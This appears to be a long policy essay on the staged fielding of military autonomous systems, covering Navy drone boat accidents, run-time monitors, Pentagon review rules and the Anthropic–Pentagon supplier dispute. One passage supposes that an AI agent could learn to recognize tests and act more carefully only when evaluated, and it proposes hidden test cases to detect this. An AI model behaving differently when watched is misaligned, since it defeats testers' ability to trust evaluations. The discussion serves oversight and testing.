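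Some faults look like successes in simulation and become apparent only when an operator is involved. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Josh Wallin, who helped write the CNAS study of Pentagon testing, says that many of the novel behaviors that excited people in simulations of DARPA's dogfighting software made test pilots switch it off when it flew a real jet. He was presumably describing early flights, since the pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights of September 2023. The simulator scored those behaviors by whether they won the fight and did not measure whether a pilot would tolerate them.

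### The Navy's drone boats

The US Navy is buying two kinds of small uncrewed boat, the 16-foot Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC) from BlackSea Technologies and the 24-foot Corsair from Saronic. A Navy test off California in July 2025 that included boats from both companies went badly wrong.

Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report, says that one drone boat stalled unexpectedly and that, while officials tried to fix a software fault, another hit its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. One boat was BlackSea's and the other Saronic's. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone on Drone Boat Collision Off California* (2025) adds that the moving boat hit a wave just before the impact and appeared to continue on its course afterward. The moving boat's software may not have registered either the obstacle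 or the collision, though a video can't establish that.

Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The support boat's captain fell into the water but declined medical attention after the rescue.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error. The problems included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The account comes from one anonymous source, and the Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment. If the account is right, testing each system separately could easily have missed the communication failures, because they occurred between the systems.

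After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had acquired technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. L3Harris was one of the companies supplying control software. The Navy office that buys the boats also came under review after a series of setbacks. The Pentagon didn't answer questions about the cause of the collision, and L3Harris stood behind its product, so the pause doesn't prove that its software was at fault.

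#### Trials and combat in 2026

In June 2026 a Corsair sea drone helped rescue two soldiers whose Army helicopter had gone down near the Strait of Hormuz. They climbed aboard, and the boat carried them out of an area exposed to Iranian fire. In July three Corsairs carrying explosives struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Bandar Abbas, in Iran. Central Command called the strike the first American use of sea drones in combat.

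The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Forces Use Unmanned Bomb Boat to Attack Iranian Shipyard* (2026) notes that American aircraft had already destroyed radars and air defenses in the area. It infers from the choice of a drone boat for a daylight attack that the port had become a suitable place to test a new weapon. If so, the attack was a reasonable way to begin limited operational use, because defenses were weak and the target was stationary. But it provides little evidence of how the boats would perform under jamming or near friendly ships. Central Command said the attack succeeded, though its video ends without a damage assessment.

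The GARC took part in its first live-fire exercise five days later, during the sinking of a retired warship off Hawaii, according to Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026). Sarah Weinstein, who commands the unit, had said in June that the boat was designed for a limited set of tasks and that her sailors had adapted it to do escort and surveillance as well. Finding new uses is one purpose of a trial, but each new task also changes the boat's stage of fielding, and good results from scouting don't show that it can safely escort another ship.

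The Navy plans to use "Delegated Autonomy Levels" to define what each unit may do independently. A unit's level would depend partly on how well it can sense its surroundings and work out what matters. The levels could become fielding stages if a unit has to demonstrate those abilities in trials before it gets a higher level.

#### Whether buying outran the trials

| Order | Public evidence by then | Evidence that came later |
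|---|---|---|
| BlackSea boats, at least $160 million by August 2025 | Demonstrations, exercises and the 2025 accidents | First live-fire exercise, July 2026 |
| Corsairs, $392 million, December 2025 | Prototype trials | First rescue and first strike, June and July 2026 |
| 30 medium vessels, about $1.2 billion, September 2026 | One phase of sea trials | Service with the fleet, after delivery |

BlackSea was already building dozens of boats a month in August 2025. One boat in the collision footage was numbered GARC-096, which suggests production was well under way when the accidents happened. The Corsair order came five months after the collision. Anadolu's *US sea drones enter combat* reports that Navy Secretary John Phelan credited the service with moving from prototype to production in under 12 months. Because the Navy and the manufacturers wouldn't discuss the collision, outsiders can't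 tell whether anyone fixed the fault and repeated the test before the Corsair order.

The medium vessels are much larger, and the Navy wants them to carry 25 metric tons for 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots, which takes 100 hours. A vessel that breaks down once a month on average would complete that voyage about 87 percent of the time, so one success is weak evidence that a vessel could last through a long deployment. Ceder (2026), in *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M*, reports that seven companies completed the first phase of sea trials and that three of them won orders for ten vessels each. Richards, writing after a court ruling in October, still expected the seven companies' demonstrations to end the following month. Either his schedule was out of date or the Navy placed its orders while trials were still running.

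The 2025 trials exposed a dangerous problem while the harm was limited to damaged boats and a captain in the water, which is part of what an early stage is for. They also led the Pentagon to restrict one supplier. It is harder to argue that the trials worked as a gate, since large orders went ahead and nobody has explained what evidence supported them. The Navy could answer, as the Air Force does about its CCA, that ordering a vehicle doesn't authorize it to fight. That answer is stronger for the 30 medium vessels, which won't start to arrive until 2027, than for boats that were sent to war within a year of the collision.

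The lessons also have to reach the people who buy the systems. According to Richards, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in January 2026 that the Navy doesn't consistently include the fleet organizations that operate ships when it plans operational tests. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that Pentagon policies for the two kinds of program that account for most weapons spending largely leave out repeated testing and continuing feedback from users.

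By October the Theodore Roosevelt carrier strike group had deployed with an uncrewed vessel, according to Shephard Media's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* The Navy has not disclosed the vessel's type or what it carries, so it is impossible to tell which of these trials supports its use.

### Run-time monitors and fallback modes

A run-time monitor might have prevented the California collision. Such a monitor repeatedly predicts what will happen if the AI continues. If the prediction crosses a fixed limit, the monitor takes over and starts a *fallback mode*, a simple action such as stopping. Because the monitor does so little, engineers can check it far more thoroughly than the AI, and testers can let the AI approach its limits without relying on the AI to stay within them.

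Hobbs and colleagues combine a *guardrail*, which enforces hard limits such as keeping a sensor away from the Sun, with a *watchdog*, which monitors the inside of the neural network for signs that its performance is about to get worse. The watchdog could give people time to act before the guardrail is needed.

A guardrail depends on timely data. Suppose a boat is traveling at 35 knots, or 18 meters per second, toward a stalled one. The monitor takes one second to react, during which the boat covers 18 meters. If the boat then slows by three meters per second every second, it needs another 54 meters to stop, or 72 in all. Engineers therefore set the monitor to act at 80 meters. But if the stalled boat's position reaches the monitor through a chain of messages that adds a two-second delay, the boats are only 44 meters apart when the monitor registers 80. They will collide at about 25 knots,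 even though the monitor worked as designed.

Engineers could raise the limit to 120 meters to allow for the delay. But if the boats normally travel 100 meters apart, the monitor would keep stopping them unnecessarily, and crews would be tempted to switch it off. Auto GCAS's designers faced the same problem with pilots, and solved it by making the system intervene as late as it safely could.

The fallback can be dangerous too. Even stopping carries a risk, since a stationary boat contributed to the incident off California. A boat that circles may run into nearby boats, and one that returns to base may lead an enemy there. The safest choice depends on what is nearby, so testers need to try the fallback in traffic as well as in empty water. A boat under tow also needs a physical way to cut its engine that works whatever its software does, as the towing accident showed.

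Watchdogs have a different weakness, which is false alarms. Suppose one minute in every 10,000 precedes a failure, and the watchdog flags 95 percent of those minutes but also 1 percent of normal ones. In a week of continuous running, or about 10,000 minutes, it would give roughly one useful alarm and 100 false ones. If every alarm stopped the boat, the boat would stop about 14 times a day. It would be more practical for an alarm to alert a person or slow the boat, and to leave the hard stop to the guardrail.

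A monitor can also hide the AI's failures by intervening, as a good gunner does. Whoever decides at the next gate should therefore count each justified intervention as a failure of the AI, especially if the next stage relaxes the monitor's limits.

### What early stages miss

Even with all these methods, some failures are likely to escape small, cautious stages.

*Rare events* need more exposure than an early stage provides. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, out of what the Defense Science Board thought were millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. No exercise flies that much friendly traffic past a battery. Simulation can create more encounters, but only of the kinds its programmers have imagined.

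*Enemy adaptation* begins in earnest once the enemy has seen the weapon. Anadolu cites an Atlantic Council finding that Ukraine's sea drones helped force Russia's Black Sea Fleet to operate more cautiously and defensively. Drones developed against ships at sea may then have the different task of attacking ships that rarely leave port. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the Pentagon's first AI chief, said at the event where Wallin spoke that an adversary will also try to corrupt the AI. A commander can prepare by holding back some of a system's abilities in early use, but the early stages then provide no evidence about them.

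*Effects of large numbers* depend on how systems interact. The California collision needed two boats, so a trial with one would have missed it. Two boats form one pair that can collide, ten form 45, and 50 form 1,225. Mixed fleets add more possible interactions because each pair may also combine different software. Wallin said that nobody can practically test every combination of uncrewed aircraft, boats and command software, and that some will behave in unexpected ways. Adding boats in steps helps if each step is small enough for the crew to notice new interactions before the next.

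*Conditions found only in war* include long periods of continuous use, like the ones that made Patriot's tracking drift. Military Times lists others, such as having to communicate and navigate despite enemy interference. Distance is another. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Navy's top officer, accepts that uncrewed systems have proved themselves on land in Ukraine but doubts that their success will carry over easily to the Pacific, across 5,000 nautical miles of ocean. Even combat may not test a system under hard conditions. The defenses at Bandar Abbas, for example, were probably already weak.

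*Behavior that changes during a test* is the hardest failure to find, because a better score may mean only that the system has recognized the test. In the best-known example, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognized laboratory emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only then. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI agent could learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it. For example, a command-post agent trained on many descriptions of exercises might check its sources carefully when a scenario has invented place names, and less carefully when the names are real. It is unclear whether military agents do this. Testers can look for it by hiding test cases in ordinary work and comparing the results with those of announced tests. A large gap would be a reason to distrust the announced tests.

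### GAO's review of ten AI projects

Early stages miss so much that someone has to keep looking for failures after fielding. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office reported on how the Pentagon applies its principles for responsible AI. It surveyed ten parts of the department about one project each. The projects include tools that identify targets, process surveillance data and support tactical decisions.

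In a 2021 memo, the Pentagon set out six tenets for responsible AI that encourage real-time monitoring. Most of the ten projects had taken at least initial steps to follow them. But according to KJZZ, three of the ten officials did not know whether monitoring would continue after deployment, and four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets. The misaligned requirements may matter more, because a contractor has little reason to build in recording equipment that isn't in the requirements.

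The three "don't know" answers are troubling, even in a small sample that included early-stage projects, because the people building a system should know what data it must record. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets come from a memo, not a formal instruction, which may explain why some projects don't follow them closely.

The Pentagon office that should help oversee AI is short-staffed. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office's responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten positions in February, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete in April. A working council on responsible AI stopped meeting in late 2024 and resumed only in August 2025. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that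 four parts of the department had problems during the gap that they thought more collaboration could have eased.

GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the staffing shortage. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October. Officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring.

### What monitoring and withdrawal require

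HS Today's *‘Critical Oversight, Resources, and Provisions’ Needed for DoD Acquisitions* reports that GAO wants continuous monitoring because new data can make a deployed system worse. To notice this, the commander needs a record of the software's decisions, the version that produced them, the sensor data and what the target turned out to be. She also needs a figure for normal performance and a limit that triggers action.

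Setting that limit involves a trade-off between early warning and false alarms. The gun normally makes about ten wrong selections a month. If the commander investigates whenever there are 16 or more, she will investigate in about one month in 20 by chance alone. If the true rate doubles to 20 a month, she has an 84 percent chance of noticing in the first month. Checking weekly and investigating at six or more might warn her three weeks sooner, but it would raise the chance of at least one false alarm in a month to about 16 percent.

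These figures depend on somebody identifying the wrong selections. While the gun fires only with the gunner's consent, the gunner's rejections help identify them. Once it fires on its own, analysts have to work out what it hit from recordings and wreckage. Monitoring then takes more work, so a plan for this stage should include the analysts' time.

Updates make monitoring more urgent. Shanahan expects AI updates to arrive within hours or days in wartime and doubts that every one can go back to a central test site. He suggests qualifying some people to test AI within their own units. These testers could check whether an update has made the gun perform worse on a fixed set of recorded cases, but this check can't reveal new kinds of failure.

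Withdrawal takes as much preparation as fielding. The gunners must still be able to work the gun by hand, so they have to practice even when the software works well. Technicians need a copy of the previous version and a tested way to reinstall it. If fifty guns share a fault, somebody needs a list of which guns run which version and a way to reach all of them quickly. A mix of suppliers also helps. The Navy has ordered ten medium vessels from each of three companies, so if one design fails, the Navy could keep the other twenty vessels at sea, provided they don't share the faulty part.

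Boats far from port are harder to withdraw, because an order to stop may not get through. The Navy could instead grant each boat a permission that expires after, say, 24 hours unless a commander renews it. A boat with a known fault would then lose its authority even if nobody could contact it. But an enemy who jammed the link for a day would disarm every boat in the area, including those without faults.

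## Who may open a gate, hold it shut or reverse it

A boat's permission that expires after 24 hours protects people only if whoever renews it will sometimes refuse, and the same is true of every other gate. Suppose the air-base gun has finished another month of firing only with human consent, and its developers now want it to fire unless a human vetoes it. Whoever decides should be independent, with neither their career nor their budget depending on the decision. They need information, including results that make the gun look bad, and the power to refuse without being quietly bypassed.

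Few people who work with a weapon have everything they need to decide whether it should move to the next stage. If a tester discovers the problem of overlapping countdowns but can only write a report, the gun may advance anyway. A general has the power to refuse, but will probably approve after seeing only the developers' slides.

| Who decides | Independence | Information | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
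| Program manager | Weak, since superiors judge managers on schedule and cost | Good on tests, poorer on use in the field | Can delay a weapon, but has little reason to |
| Commander | Mixed, since she suffers from a bad gun and from having no gun | Best on local conditions, poor on other bases | Can restrict her own gun at once |
| Independent tester | Strong | Good, for the systems the tester examines | Usually reports to someone else, who decides |
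| Legislator | Fairly strong, unless the factory is in the district | Depends on what the department discloses | Can withhold money or change the law, slowly |
| Supplier | Weak when a sale depends on the answer | Knows the software best and its use least | Can refuse to sell |

Since nobody in the table is good at everything, it makes sense to let any one person close a gate but require several to open it. But if five people judge separately and each wrongly blocks a sound system one time in ten, together they will block about 41 percent of sound systems. The base may then face a raid with a working gun that nobody is allowed to use.

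The Air Force's 2003 ban on Patriot firing without its permission had a similar drawback. The Air Force was well placed to refuse permission because Patriot wasn't its program and its own aircraft were at risk. But for the same reasons, it had less cause to worry about the missiles Patriot was there to stop.

### The two senior reviews

Under Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon that isn't exempt needs approval from three senior officials at each of two gates, one before formal development and one before fielding. Any one of the three can hold the gate shut by withholding approval. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-ranking American officer, take part at both gates. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first gate and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who oversees buying,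 at the second.

Before development, reviewers mostly examine a design and some plans. They check that the design meets the directive's standards for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that aren't targets. They also ask for a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they must be shown that the weapon has passed the tests the directive requires, that crews have adequate training, and that someone is monitoring for changes that could cause failures. This order is sensible because the first review can catch a design flaw, such as a gun the operator has no way to stop, before anyone spends years building the weapon.

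The reviewers have plenty of power but are less independent than they look. Two of the four officials are responsible for developing or buying weapons, and all four answer to the Secretary of Defense. The director of operational testing has a representative on the working group that supports the reviewers, but no vote. Requiring three signatures also adds less protection than one might expect. If each reviewer wrongly approved an unsafe weapon half the time and they judged separately, all three would approve it one time in eight. But they rely on the same working group, so a misleading test summary would probably mislead all three.

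The reviews also miss some of the steps that matter in phased fielding. After approval, a weapon needs a new review only if the weapon or the conditions of its use change substantially. The Department of Defense doesn't list an increase in quantity among those changes, so an approved gun could go from one copy to 500 without another review. The directive also doesn't name anyone who must withdraw an approval if monitoring turns up a fault. The service that owns the weapon must notice and deal with changes that call for more testing, which leaves reversal to the organization that wanted the weapon.

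#### Exemptions

Besides semi-autonomous weapons and supervised guns that defend a base, the directive exempts supervised weapons that protect crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed drones, against sudden or massed attacks. It also exempts autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, even if unsupervised. A jammer that cuts a drone's radio link would presumably qualify.

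There are good reasons for both exemptions. A ship under missile attack has little time for anything but defending itself, and a jammer's mistakes are usually reversible. But the first exemption covers only weapons meant to select equipment, and a weapon can mistakenly attack targets outside that limit. A Patriot system defending a base against missiles in automatic mode seems to fit the exemption closely, yet one shot down a friendly F/A-18.

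The services are responsible for submitting weapons that need a review, and the working group advises on whether a weapon needs one only if someone asks. The department must document each decision that a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. An auditor can use that record later, but nobody independent has to agree at the time. Regional commanders have less freedom and must ensure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon outside its exemption without specific approval. The gun's commander therefore can't let it fire by itself on her own authority, even if the manufacturer has built that setting into the control panel.

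Many of the programs described so far may never reach a senior review. The Air Force says that only a person can decide to release a weapon from its uncrewed jets, which would make the jets semi-autonomous. A drone boat that rams a target chosen by an operator would fall into the same class. This classification depends heavily on whether the operator really chooses. Patriot and Minab suggest that this can depend on how much time and information the operator has.

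#### The waiver

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need". Any of the four reviewing officials may request a waiver, so a reviewer who wants a weapon could try to bypass a colleague who doesn't. Even with a waiver, the testing rules and the separate requirement for a legal review still apply.

A waiver like this is necessary because an enemy could introduce a new weapon in the middle of a war and the defense might have to respond in weeks. But the directive doesn't define an urgent need, set an end date for the waiver or require anyone to complete the skipped review later. Hegseth's counter-drone memo encourages time-limited approvals, which would suit the waiver too. For instance, the deputy secretary could let fifty guns fire alone for 60 days. After that, operators would again be able to veto each shot, unless the reviewers had approved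 letting the guns keep firing alone.

#### What has passed

The Pentagon doesn't publish a list of the weapons it has reviewed, so outsiders can't tell how many it has approved, refused or exempted from review. In November 2023 a Pentagon spokeswoman would not tell the Associated Press whether the department was assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon. A law passed in December 2024 requires yearly reports to Congress's defense committees on the lethal autonomous weapons the department has approved and deployed, so some members should know more than the public.

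Some secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy could exploit a description of a weapon's limits. A yearly count of approvals, refusals and waivers would reveal much less, and it would show whether the reviewers ever refuse. If they approved twenty submissions out of twenty, programs might be submitting only good weapons, or the review might have become a formality. Someone would have to read a few of the files to find out which.

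### Memorandum 11 and the missing revision

On 5 June 2026 the White House issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which ordered the Secretary of Defense to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and then review it every year. By early December the Pentagon had published no revision.

A new directive may exist without having been made public. NDTV reports that the Pentagon approved its revised targeting doctrine in April without telling the public, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. Until a new directive is published, a program planning its first review for 2027 can prepare only for the 2023 criteria, which may no longer apply by then.

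The memorandum gives some clues about what a revision might contain. It directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but doesn't specify whether the senior reviews are among them. It also calls for rigorous testing, an AI test range and, within 120 days, standard methods for testing AI used in national security. A revision could follow all of this and keep both reviews, or it could cut one and rely on the new test methods instead. Cutting a review would be a mistake unless someone with the power to refuse approval had to examine the test results.

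Its assurance clauses require AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. *Controllable* means that someone can monitor and correct what the system does. *Robust* means that it performs well in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". That definition fits awkwardly with phased fielding, which keeps a system out of conditions where it hasn't been tested. The two are compatible if robustness serves as a backup to those limits. For example, if fog rolls in over a gun approved only for clear weather, the gun should still recognize a helicopter while the crew takes over. But a program office might also take the definition as a reason to drop the clear-weather restriction.

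Under another clause, no company or adversary may be able to prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year and must report each exception within 30 days to two of the president's assistants. These controls are tighter than those on the directive's waiver for weapons. The memorandum limits a supplier's power to stop the use of a system, but it does not specify who inside the government must be able to refuse the next stage.

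### What Congress can do

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, sent Hegseth a letter with six questions and requested answers by 26 June (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, both from weapons and from software that recommends targets, and how the department balances speed against the risk that an enemy will manipulate its systems. He also asked what protects civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether allies receive briefings about autonomous weapons on their territory. Finally, he asked how many people work on preventing civilian harm from these weapons, and whether any of them are in the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

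His most original question is whether adversaries might deliberately cause accidents so that the United States loses its bases. Suppose the air-base gun is in an allied country, and an enemy learns that its software mistakes a certain glider for a drone. Without attacking, the enemy could arrange for a few such gliders to fly past, and the host government may close the base if the gun shoots one down. In the gun's assurance case, that would raise the severity of a single wrong shot far above the value of the glider and its pilot's insurance, so even a low error rate might be unacceptable.

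Congress can hold a gate shut, but one senator's letter can only draw attention to it. The department can rewrite the directive, which is its own policy, but only Congress could remove a review that it had written into the annual defense bill. So far Congress has mostly asked for information. A December 2023 law requires the department to notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so members may see a revision before the public does.

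Legislation is poorly suited to deciding individual gates because a bill takes most of a year. Congress can't judge whether version 5 of the gun's software is ready for use in rain, but it can specify who makes that judgment, what evidence they must see and what they must disclose. It can also fund the people who do the work.

### The independent test office

That last power matters for the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the closest thing to an independent tester. The office sets standards for realistic testing of autonomous weapons and for the data that programs collect after fielding. It also approves the operational test plans of the largest programs and any others on its oversight list, and judges whether those programs have met the standards. The services run the tests themselves, but for programs on the list, at least one reviewer of the results works outside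 the service that wants the weapon.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. He argued that the office did redundant and non-essential work that got in the way of deploying good systems quickly, and he expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

His argument has some merit. Two sets of testers can ask for the same data, and a program's staff learn nothing while they wait six months for a signature. But a second reviewer is useful because they repeat some of the first reviewer's work. In the month's log of the gun's errors, a service tester might only count ten wrong selections, while someone with no stake in the date might notice that eight of them happened on two afternoons.

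In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the test office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 active rapid-fielding efforts. The figure doesn't show how much the cuts contributed, since the office has always overseen only a selected list. A low share might be right if the other 95 efforts were for equipment such as radios and trucks. A low share is more worrying for autonomous weapons, because many of them are cheap and arrive through rapid programs, and a program with a small budget is easier to leave off the list. The directive's testing rules still apply to every autonomous weapon, but if a weapon is not on the list, the service that buys it also judges whether it has passed.

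A better rule would choose programs by what their software is allowed to do. The office could automatically oversee any weapon whose software selects targets, whatever the weapon costs. With 46 people, the office would probably have to drop some other work.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon plans to put its scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and to send the president their choice of commander by 7 January.

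The command would lead autonomous warfare across the whole force, working with industry to build and sustain large numbers of inexpensive uncrewed systems. It would have "service-like authorities", meaning powers like those of the Army or Navy. The leaders' plans already include career fields for robotics specialists and powers over acquisition. Creating such a command requires legislation, and the leaders planned to discuss the authorities with Congress by the end of December. If Congress doesn't act, they wrote, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

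Concentrating this much authority in one headquarters would make it easier to collect and share information. The headquarters could require every unit to report near misses in the same format, and could tell fifty gun crews about a shared fault within an hour.

Independence would suffer, however, because the September plan gives operational testing and deployment to the same task force. Its leaders would judge whether a system is ready while also being responsible for getting it into use. The approved mission includes building rapidly and "winning the cost exchange", and the milestones in Vincent's account don't include a rule for who may refuse a new stage. For a weapon that isn't exempt, the command would still need the senior approvals under the 2023 directive. For everything else, it would help if the operational testers reported to the independent test office as well as to the command,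 so that a commander in a hurry couldn't keep a bad result inside the command.

### Whether a supplier may hold a gate shut

In 2026 a supplier tried to refuse a stage that none of these officials had publicly ruled out. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's language model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked in the fall of 2025 for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

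#### The reasons on each side

Anthropic's argument about weapons rested largely on evidence. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He said the proposed limits were based on knowledge of how the models behave and where they fail, not on second-guessing military operations. The company also said that dropping the limits would contradict its founding values, an objection that no test could remove. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

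The Pentagon's main reason was that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how to fight, within the law. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that a hostile supplier might disable the model or change its behavior in the middle of an operation. He also said Anthropic's leaders had described having the Pentagon call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the conservative think tank America First Policy Institute, likewise objects to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

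The complaint about phone calls is strong. A gunner has 12 seconds to stop a slow drone, and no commander could plan a defense around whether someone at a software company answers the phone. The fear of sabotage is much less justified. The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts or alter or shut down a deployed model. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new model before approving it for operations.

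The two sides may have been closer on autonomous weapons than the dispute suggests. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department didn't want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If so, they disagreed mostly about who should be able to change that position later.

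#### What the courts decided

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. He later issued formal designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, in National Law Review, describes the second ruling.

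| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law in question | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose conduct counts | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Whether the risk must involve bad intent | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To retaliate for public criticism | Because of a contract dispute |
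| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

The courts could reach different results on the legal definition without contradicting each other, because the laws use different words. The appeals court accepted that the district court had reasonably found no bad motive on Anthropic's part. But the courts do contradict each other on why the Pentagon acted. The district court noted that, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. The appeals court pointed out that the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy for AI safety.

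The appeals court's reasoning also matters for other suppliers, because the court held that training a model not to perform certain tasks counts as "manipulating" the product, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions the government dislikes. Seventeen former officials make a similar argument in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, saying that companies can't promise safe products if any safeguard may lead to a designation.

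On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November because it saw no legal question of broad importance. Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

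#### A smaller role for suppliers

For now, a supplier can refuse to sell, but it can't count on staying in the Pentagon's systems while forbidding a use the Pentagon considers lawful. Even a refusal to sell holds the gate shut only for the supplier's own product, because the Pentagon can turn to a competitor. Anthropic's restriction was also weak because it was a promise in a contract, and the company could not see whether anyone kept it.

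I think the Pentagon is right that a supplier shouldn't have the last word on a military gate. A company can't see the battlefield and answers to its owners, and a different company might use the same veto for worse reasons. But that doesn't justify punishing a supplier for saying its product isn't ready. The appeals court accepted the Pentagon's preference for a "clean break" over a slower review of each system that used Claude, though such a review is how a gate normally works. A review could have kept Claude in the jobs where it performed well and left the question of weapons for later.

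Suppliers know things about their software that gate reviewers need to know, but they will be less willing to share them if they could lose every defense contract by doing so. The Pentagon could require each supplier to state in writing which uses it considers its product unready for, provide the test results behind that judgment, and protect the supplier from retaliation. The reviewers could overrule the supplier, but they would have to explain why in writing. If the gun's manufacturer warned that version 5 had never faced more than three drones at once, the commander could still approve it for larger raids, but she would first have to find out how it performs against four.

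## The argument for phasing, and the case for speed

Every gate takes time, and a base that is waiting for a better gun can lose people while it waits. Phased fielding is worth the wait only if five things are true:

1. Some failures appear only when people use a system.
2. Early stages can reveal those failures at a lower cost than full fielding would.
3. What people learn at one stage still applies at the next.
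4. The people in charge will stop when the evidence is bad.
5. The harm avoided exceeds the cost of the delay.

The argument needs all five, so an opponent has to defeat only one.

### What early stages teach

The Navy's experience with Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, suggests that even long testing can miss failures that appear in real use, though an opponent might argue that more thorough testing could find them first. Steckler recounts that the Navy awarded the contract in 2012 and the aircraft flew a year later, but the Navy cleared it for operations only in 2019, after six years of development and safety assessments. A series of accidents in 2020 still grounded the fleet for months, and in 2024 the Navy decided to get rid of it. Supporters of speed can fairly ask what those six years achieved. But if long testing misses faults that appear within a year or so of use, it makes sense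 to gather some of the evidence earlier, in limited use.

Limited use misses faults too, especially rare ones and those an enemy has yet to exploit. It can still be worthwhile if it catches common faults while few people depend on the system. During the Vietnam War, the American military fielded the M-16 rifle so quickly that marines had to fight with a weapon that often failed. If one company had tried the rifle first, a fault that common would probably have shown up within weeks, and the company could have gone back to its old rifles.

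Frequent updates are a better reason to doubt phasing, because lessons about one version may not apply to the next. In a January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, set a goal of deploying the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. If suppliers release a model every two months, a three-month trial of one model will still be running when the next arrives.

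But many lessons have little to do with the model. In Ukraine, the catapults that launch larger drones break after roughly twenty launches, and friendly drones and jammers interfere with each other's frequencies. Those problems remain whichever software is aboard. Each new version of the software can mistake different things for targets, so testers have to repeat that part of the trial.

The premise that people will stop is the hardest to defend. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, describes a program that began pairing Apache attack helicopters with Shadow drones in 2014. The Shadow took a long time to launch, couldn't fly in some wind and rain that Apaches could handle, and gave busy helicopter crews another job. It soon became clear that the pairing didn't make units more effective, and some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war. The Army kept the program until 2025,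 at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for the squadron's commitment to the pairing.

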